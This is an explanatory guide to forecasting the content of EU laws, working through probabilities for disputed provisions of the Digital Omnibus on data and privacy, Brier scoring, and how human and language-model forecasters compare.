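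3. Estimate the date from similar acts, and treat the Commission's planned quarter as the earliest likely date.
4. Mark every provision that the underlying law dictates, and copy it into the forecast unchanged.
5. Compare the rest with earlier acts of the same type. Wording that a committee has already approved once is less likely to change.
6. Read the feedback for specific requests, and give each attacked detail about an even chance of moving. For numbers, use the midpoint between the draft and the main request.
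7. Check the committee register for a newer version, and start again from that text if there is one.

The method can be tried on the implementing act that the Commission has drafted for the AI Office's own procedures for AI systems, which the 2026 amendment introduced. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) is dated 19 November. If the usual four-week feedback window was open that day, and the act takes as long as the two adopted ones, adoption would come in March or early April 2027. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, supports the draft's rules on access to files and limitation periods, but wants more protection for people who give the Commission information and equal treatment over time limits. The act of July 2026 is the natural comparison for step 5, and its 21-day minimum is a better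 guess for the reply period than 14 days.

Some signals should raise the expected amount of change:

- Lawmakers are amending the law that the act implements.
- The Commission extends the feedback period, or another EU body has yet to give its opinion.
- Commenters with different interests object to the same clause.
- The disputed detail is a number that the Commission chose itself.
- The chair sends the committee an amended draft or calls another meeting without a vote.
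- The planned adoption date passes without an explanation.

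## Building a probability forecast and scoring it

Giving a criticized detail of an implementing act an even chance of changing is a crude probability forecast. A forecast for a whole law needs a probability for every disputed provision, reached by a method that someone else could repeat, and a score once the law is published. The worked example is the Digital Omnibus on data and privacy. The Commission proposed it on the same day as the AI amendment, and Parliament was still debating it in December 2026.

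### From drafts to probabilities

1. Check where the file stands, and list each institution's latest text with the date on which officials wrote it.
2. Split the file into provisions, each with one legal effect that a lawyer could check with a yes, a no or a number.
3. Record what every version contains on each provision, including rules that a later version dropped.
4. Where both mandates contain the same rule, give it a 95% chance of becoming law.
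5. Where the mandates differ on a number, place them on an issue scale and start from their average. Where they differ on a rule, start with 60% for a solution between the mandates, 15% for each mandate's own text and 10% for something outside both.
6. Adjust for salience, deadlines and the cost of failure. Move a probability by at most 15 points for each, and write down the reason.
7. Keep at least 5% for a solution that is in no draft, and 10% or more if the talks will be long or the technology is changing quickly.
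8. Spread a forecast number over several values until the average miss it implies matches past errors.
9. Make all forecasts of content conditional on the law passing, and forecast its adoption and date separately.
10. Write down how each question will resolve, date the forecast, and score it against the published law.

Splitting the file into rows takes the most care. In the data omnibus, "AI training" covers at least two provisions. One would let companies that develop or run AI systems rely on legitimate interest, a GDPR ground for using personal data without consent. The other would create an exception to the ban on processing sensitive data, such as health records. A Council of the EU note shows that the Council presidency asked governments about the two separately, and they have developed separately. The presidency proposed limiting the exception to "incidental and residual" processing,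 according to another Council of the EU paper. A later text also excluded data collected through prompts, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. A single row for AI training could not have recorded these changes.

The 95% probability for shared rules is a judgement, because nobody has measured how often such rules survive. The three main changes that both mandates made to the AI amendment all became law, but three cases are too few to distinguish 95% from 80%. Anyone with a few finished four-column documents could estimate the rate by counting how many shared rules survived.

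The starting probabilities for points where the mandates conflict come from the 18 disputed points scored earlier on the GDPR, the Copyright Directive, the Digital Markets Act, the AI Act and its amendment. The final text fell between the two mandates on 13 points, matched Parliament's on three, fell outside both on two and never matched the Council's. Because the Council's zero is largely due to which issues were chosen, the procedure gives the two institutions equal chances of having their text adopted.

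Forecasting a yes-or-no rule that only one mandate contains requires one more assumption, because a compromise could produce either a weaker binding rule or only a non-binding recital. If the two are equally likely, the rule survives in some binding form with a probability of 15% plus half of 60%, or 45%.

If one mandate does not exist yet, as with the data omnibus, the forecaster estimates how likely each possible version of it is, works out the chances of each outcome under each version, and averages the results, weighted by how likely each version is.

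The spread of a numerical forecast can be checked with arithmetic. Governments want to stop websites from asking users about cookies again for four months after they accept or refuse, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The Commission had proposed at least half a year without repeated requests. Suppose Parliament also chooses six months, so that the average of the mandates is five. A forecaster might give 55% to five months, 20% each to four and six, and 5% to three, which Germany wanted. With four months at 0 on the issue scale and six at 100, an outcome of four or six misses the central forecast by 50 points, and an outcome of three misses it by 100. The average miss is then

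0.40 × 50 + 0.05 × 100 = 25 points

That is within the 24 to 27 points by which bargaining models missed under this procedure. A forecaster who gave five months a 90% probability would be claiming far more accuracy than any of those models achieved.

### Where the data omnibus stands

The proposal would amend the GDPR, the EU's cookie rules and the rules for reporting cyber incidents. Governments needed 11 months to agree on a position. Their ambassadors were due to discuss a text in late June 2026, but the presidency withdrew it for lack of support (Tar, 2026, *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support*). Around the end of September, Germany stopped a vote and proposed exempting whole groups of "low-risk" companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training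 und Co*). The Council settled its position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*).

Parliament has no mandate yet. The industry and civil liberties committees are jointly responsible, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Their two lead members disagree about the purpose of the reform. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat from Estonia, told a consumer group's event that there could be no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), wants "a real deregulation agenda". A draft report would delete several of the proposed relaxations of the GDPR and strengthen protection against online tracking, according to Tar's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (2026). Other members responded with more than 1,500 amendments.

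In October the committees were aiming for a mandate in February 2027. On 7 December *Digital Omnibus* (2026), published by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of disagreements within the EPP, the largest group. The confederation wants a more far-reaching reform, but it has no obvious reason to invent a delay.

The amendments give some idea of where the groups stand. The privacy campaign group noyb graded more than 1,000 of them for their effect on privacy. Its *Ranking* (2026) lists the EPP as the group working hardest against users' rights. The Conservatives and the Patriots also scored below zero, the liberal Renew group and the far-right Sovereigns scored zero, and the Social Democrats, the Left and the Greens scored above zero.

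GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, on the website that noyb built for the project, gives the Social Democrats and the Left +12 each and the Greens +17. The scores appear to be the number of amendments graded as good for privacy minus the number graded as bad. The Social Democrats had 37 good and 25 bad out of 167 graded amendments, and the Left had 24 good and 12 bad out of 93. Relative to the number graded, the Left's amendments leaned towards privacy about twice as strongly. The scores also treat every amendment as equally important, and noyb is campaigning against much of the reform. The ranking is good enough to show the order of the groups but too crude to place them on an issue scale.

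The forecast starts with whether and when the law will be adopted. EU leaders asked in March for agreement on all pending omnibus packages before the end of 2026, according to a Council of the EU note. Without a mandate from Parliament in December, the chance of meeting that target is almost zero. If trilogues start in March 2027 and last the seven to twelve months that De Capitani cited in court, and if editing and voting take as long as they did for the AI amendment, the law would be published between December 2027 and May 2028. The pause makes a start in March doubtful, so 15% is a fair probability for publication by the end of 2027.

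The Commission withdrew about 9% of the proposals it made between 2019 and 2024, which suggests a roughly 90% chance of adoption. But its 2017 proposal to replace the same cookie rules never became law, the largest group in Parliament is divided, and no rule takes effect automatically if the talks fail. A reasonable estimate is an 80% chance of adoption before the 2029 European elections. The probabilities for the three provisions below assume that the law passes.

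### Personal data for AI training

The legitimate-interest article has changed more often than most draft rules do.

| Date | Text | Article on legitimate interest for AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Commission proposal | Yes, Article 88c |
| February 2026 | First Council compromise | Yes |
| April 2026 | Second Council compromise | Rejected |
| June 2026 | Later Council compromise | No |
| 2 October 2026 | Irish presidency draft | Yes, with a right to object |
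| 21 October 2026 | Council mandate | Yes, Article 88bis |

The digital rights network EDRi was still criticising the article in March, in *The Digital Omnibus*. The April text went so far in the other direction that Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In June, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) reported that what remained of several GDPR reforms had largely moved into recitals and regulators' guidance. The article returned four months later.

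Objections inside the Council persisted, but most were not strong enough to decide how a government voted. In comments compiled by the Council of the EU, Latvia wrote in March that a special rule for one technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. Ströbele Romero reports that Latvia still objected in October, as did Bulgaria, Estonia and Spain, but of these four only Estonia voted against the mandate. Germany also voted against it, yet noyb's *AI* (2026) counts Germany among the article's supporters. Both reports can be true because a government votes on the whole package, so a forecaster cannot infer its view of one article from that vote.

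In Parliament, the EPP can pass a mandate either with the centre-left and the liberals or with the groups to its right. Either majority would probably include some article on AI, with more conditions if the EPP works with the centre-left and the liberals. A reasonable estimate is a 65% chance that Parliament's mandate includes such an article. If it does, both mandates would contain the rule, which would then have a 95% chance of being in the final text.

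If Parliament deletes the article, the starting chance is 45%. Two facts lower it. The Council managed without the article in its spring compromises, so many governments can accept a law without it. Failure on this point would also cost companies little, because they can already rely on legitimate interest under the GDPR if they can show that their interest outweighs people's rights. A reduction of 10 points for both together gives 35%. The overall chance of an article is then

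0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.74

| What the law contains on legitimate interest and AI | Probability |
|---|---|
| An article with stricter conditions than the Council's | 45% |
| An article with the Council's conditions or looser ones | 30% |
| Only a recital or a request for regulators' guidance | 15% |
| No special rule | 5% |
| Something in no draft so far | 5% |

The final text is more likely to set stricter conditions than to keep the Council's, because the Council left Parliament room to ask for more. The Council's text refers to the right to object and companies' general duty to comply (Articles 21 and 24 of the GDPR), which noyb points out would apply without the reference. Parliament could demand a right to opt out before training starts, or protection for children's data, without removing the article. noyb calls the Council's text "digital expropriation" and would presumably consider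 such conditions too weak.

On the day Parliament adopts its mandate, the forecast would rise from 74% to 95% if the mandate includes the article, or fall to 35% if the mandate deletes it.

### The definition of personal data

The Commission wanted to change the GDPR's definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal for every organisation just because someone could identify the individual. Governments rejected this as early as February and kept the existing definition in their mandate, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The EU's data protection board and supervisor had also objected in a joint opinion. Kaljurand opposes the change too, according to Tar's (2026) *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*.

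The main reason for doubt is the EPP, whose amendments noyb says would limit the scope of privacy protection. A 20% chance that Parliament's mandate changes the definition seems fair. If it does, the 45% starting chance should fall by the full 15 points, to 30%, because the Council has held its position through every compromise text since February. If it does not, both mandates agree, leaving a 5% chance of a surprise. The forecast is 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 10%.

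That 10% applies only to the definition. Ströbele Romero reports that the Irish draft of 2 October would still have allowed pseudonymised data, in which codes or other substitutes replace names, to count as non-personal for certain recipients. The draft added security measures for such data. Companies that receive pseudonymised data could gain much of what the Commission intended even if Article 4 of the GDPR stays unchanged. The chance that the final law contains some new article on pseudonymised data is much higher, perhaps 80%, because the Commission and the Council both want one and opponents in Parliament have concentrated on the definition.

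### Browser signals instead of cookie banners

The Commission proposed that websites respect a tracking choice that users make once, for instance in their browser. According to Rudl, this was the only part of the proposal that civil society groups welcomed. The Council rejected it after opposition from countries including Germany and France. The Council would keep the existing rules but drop the consent requirement for more purposes, such as measuring audiences or keeping a device secure.

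Parliament's draft report supports stronger protection against tracking, so its mandate will probably contain a duty to respect these signals. The estimate is 65%, which allows for the EPP's disagreements. If Parliament wants the duty and the Council does not, the chance that it becomes law starts at 45%, and the opposition of the two most populous member states is a reason to lower it to 35%. If Parliament's mandate also omits the duty, the chance is 5%. The overall probability of a binding duty in the final law is 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.05, or about 25%.

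Existing law matters here, as it did in the bargaining over AI in products, because websites and advertisers can accept today's cookie banners. The governments that protect them therefore lose little if the talks on this point fail. A compromise might require only browsers above a certain size to offer the signal, or leave the standard to a later implementing act. The forecast question should therefore be whether the law obliges websites to respect the signal, and the forecaster should decide in advance whether a duty that starts years later counts.

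### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. An event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident forecast that turns out wrong scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

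Suppose that in late April 2026 a forecaster read that governments had "definitively" rejected the AI article and gave a 10% chance that the Council's mandate would contain one. The mandate did contain one, so the score is

(0.10 − 1)² = 0.81

A more cautious colleague who gave a reversal a 40% chance would have scored 0.36. If the governments had kept to their April position, the bold forecaster would have scored 0.01 and the colleague 0.16. The bold forecaster's score would therefore have been 0.15 better than the colleague's without a reversal and 0.45 worse with one, so the extra confidence improved the expected score only if the chance of a reversal was below 25%.

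A forecaster can score each row of the AI training table as a separate yes-or-no question and average the scores. If the law fails, questions about its content are void, because nobody can say what it would have contained. One legislative file is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because one surprise can dominate the average and provisions settled in the same trade are not independent.

A low score can also come from easy questions. John Nay (2017), in *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model*, studied nearly 70,000 bills from the United States Congress between 2001 and 2015, of which only 2,513 became law. Someone who gave every bill a 3.6% chance, without reading any, would have had an average Brier score of about 0.035. Most EU proposals pass, so giving each one a high chance would also score well. A fair test compares the forecast's score with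 that of a simple rule, such as using the procedure's starting chances without adjustment.

### How people and machines have done

Nay trained his models on earlier Congresses and tested them on the next one. When a bill was new, facts about its context, such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party, predicted whether it would pass better than its wording did. For the most recent version of each bill, the wording was the better predictor. Combining text and context always worked best. This fits the procedure here, which bases the forecast content on drafts and adjusts it for politics, though Nay predicted whether bills would pass Congress rather than the wording of an EU article.

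AI systems have quickly caught up with people at forecasting general questions about future events. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) tested a system that searched for news and then gave probabilities. The system's average Brier score was 0.179, worse than the 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on the websites that had asked the questions. In summer 2026, a comparison on the forecasting site Metaculus ended in a statistical tie. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on the site's own scale, down from 20 points a year earlier.

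These results justify asking an AI system for a second forecast of each provision and averaging it with the first. Combining experts' forecasts also helped before the Paris climate summit. The results are weaker evidence that AI systems can forecast legal detail, because questions about the content of EU laws are few and can take a year or more to resolve, and the surprises in the AI Act came from events and trades that did not appear in the drafts.

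A test on past laws can also overstate a model's forecasting skill, because the model may have been trained on the outcome. The final AI Act has been public since July 2024, so the training data of a model trained after that date very likely includes it, along with many articles explaining the result. Given only the three opening texts and asked for the computing threshold, such a model can reproduce the answer of 10²⁵ operations from its training. The simple forecasts missed that threshold by 75 to 100 points on the issue scale, so the model would appear to do very well on the hardest question in the file. Instructing it to ignore later events does not solve this, because its training can still affect which disputes it treats as important and which compromises it favors.

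Search tools can also reveal the outcome to a model whose training ended before the deal. A search restricted to pages from before the deal may return a page that was updated later. Halawi and colleagues reduced the risk of models already knowing the answers by using only questions that opened after the models' training data ended. For EU laws, the cleanest method is to record forecasts on files that are still open, such as the data omnibus, which has no final text yet. An easier check is to compare a model's errors on laws finished before and after its training data ended. If the errors are much larger on the later laws, the model's accuracy on the earlier ones came mostly from memory.

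### Language models as readers of drafts

Extracting positions is easier for a language model than forecasting because the answer is already in the document. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2025) asked several models to place political texts, including EU policy speeches in ten languages, on a policy scale. The best models' estimates correlated above 0.90 with benchmarks based on experts, paid coders or votes.

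A correlation of 0.90 leaves 19% of the variation in the benchmark unexplained. If positions on an issue scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the typical error is 30 × √0.19, or about 13 points, which is more than the gap between the best bargaining models. The method also cancels some mistakes by averaging over the sentences in a text, but a forecaster working on one article of a law has only a few sentences to average.

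A person should code a random sample of rows without seeing the model's answers, then compare the results. If 4 of 100 rows differ, the true error rate is probably between 1% and 10%. At 4%, about 60 of the 1,500 amendments in Parliament would have wrong entries. Scattered errors would hardly change the order of the political groups, but one might be in the compromise amendment that decides the AI article. A person should therefore read every text on which a stated probability depends.

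Models are most likely to go wrong where one provision's effect depends on another. A model that compares definitions would correctly record that the Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, but could miss the new rules on pseudonymised data elsewhere in the text. It helps to ask separately what the wording is and who would have to act differently because of it.

### Questions that nobody can resolve

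The question "Will the Digital Omnibus become law in 2026?" is ambiguous because the Commission used the name for two proposals. The one on AI became law in July 2026, and the one on data and privacy cannot become law that year, so the question resolves as yes or no depending on which proposal its author meant. Including the EU's file number, which is 2025/0360(COD) for the data and privacy proposal, makes the question unambiguous.

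Article numbers are also unreliable for defining a question. If a question referred to "Article 88c", whoever wrote it would already have to clarify it, because the Council's mandate calls the article 88bis. "Will the EU allow companies to train AI on personal data?" is worse, because the GDPR already allows this under some conditions, so the answer would be yes whatever happened to the omnibus. The question also needs to specify whether its date refers to the deal or to publication, which were seven months apart for the AI Act.

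A usable question on the AI article might be, "If the regulation in file 2025/0360(COD) appears in the Official Journal before 1 July 2029, will one of its articles, excluding recitals, state that developing or operating AI can rest on legitimate interest?" The forecaster should also say who decides doubtful cases, and give one example that counts and one that does not. Here, an article that mentions legitimate interest but only asks regulators for guidance should not count. Writing such examples often shows forecasters that they had not decided what their forecast meant.

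### When the forecast reaches the negotiators

A published forecast can affect the negotiation it predicts. If a well-known forecaster gives the AI article a 74% chance, privacy groups may campaign harder against it, and governments that dislike it may decide that further resistance is pointless. The first effect would lower the article's chances and the second would raise them, and nobody can say in advance which will be larger. Publicity can matter, as it did after the GDPR draft leaked in 2011.

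Publishing a forecast of a specific number may influence negotiators more than publishing a probability. When one side wants four months and the other six, five is already the obvious compromise, and a published forecast of five gives both sides a neutral-looking reason to accept it. The forecast would then have helped cause the outcome it predicted, so its good score would overstate the forecaster's skill.

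A lobby group might buy shares in a prediction market to make the outcome it wants look inevitable. Officials and lobbyists who know the unpublished fourth column could also trade on it. Their trades would make the price more accurate, but people trading on public drafts would lose money to them.

Someone who mainly wants to measure accuracy can give a dated, sealed copy of the forecast to a third party and publish it after the deal. This protects the score, but it gives a company nothing to plan with during the talks. A company is better off keeping a private forecast, updating it after each new mandate, and scoring it at the end.
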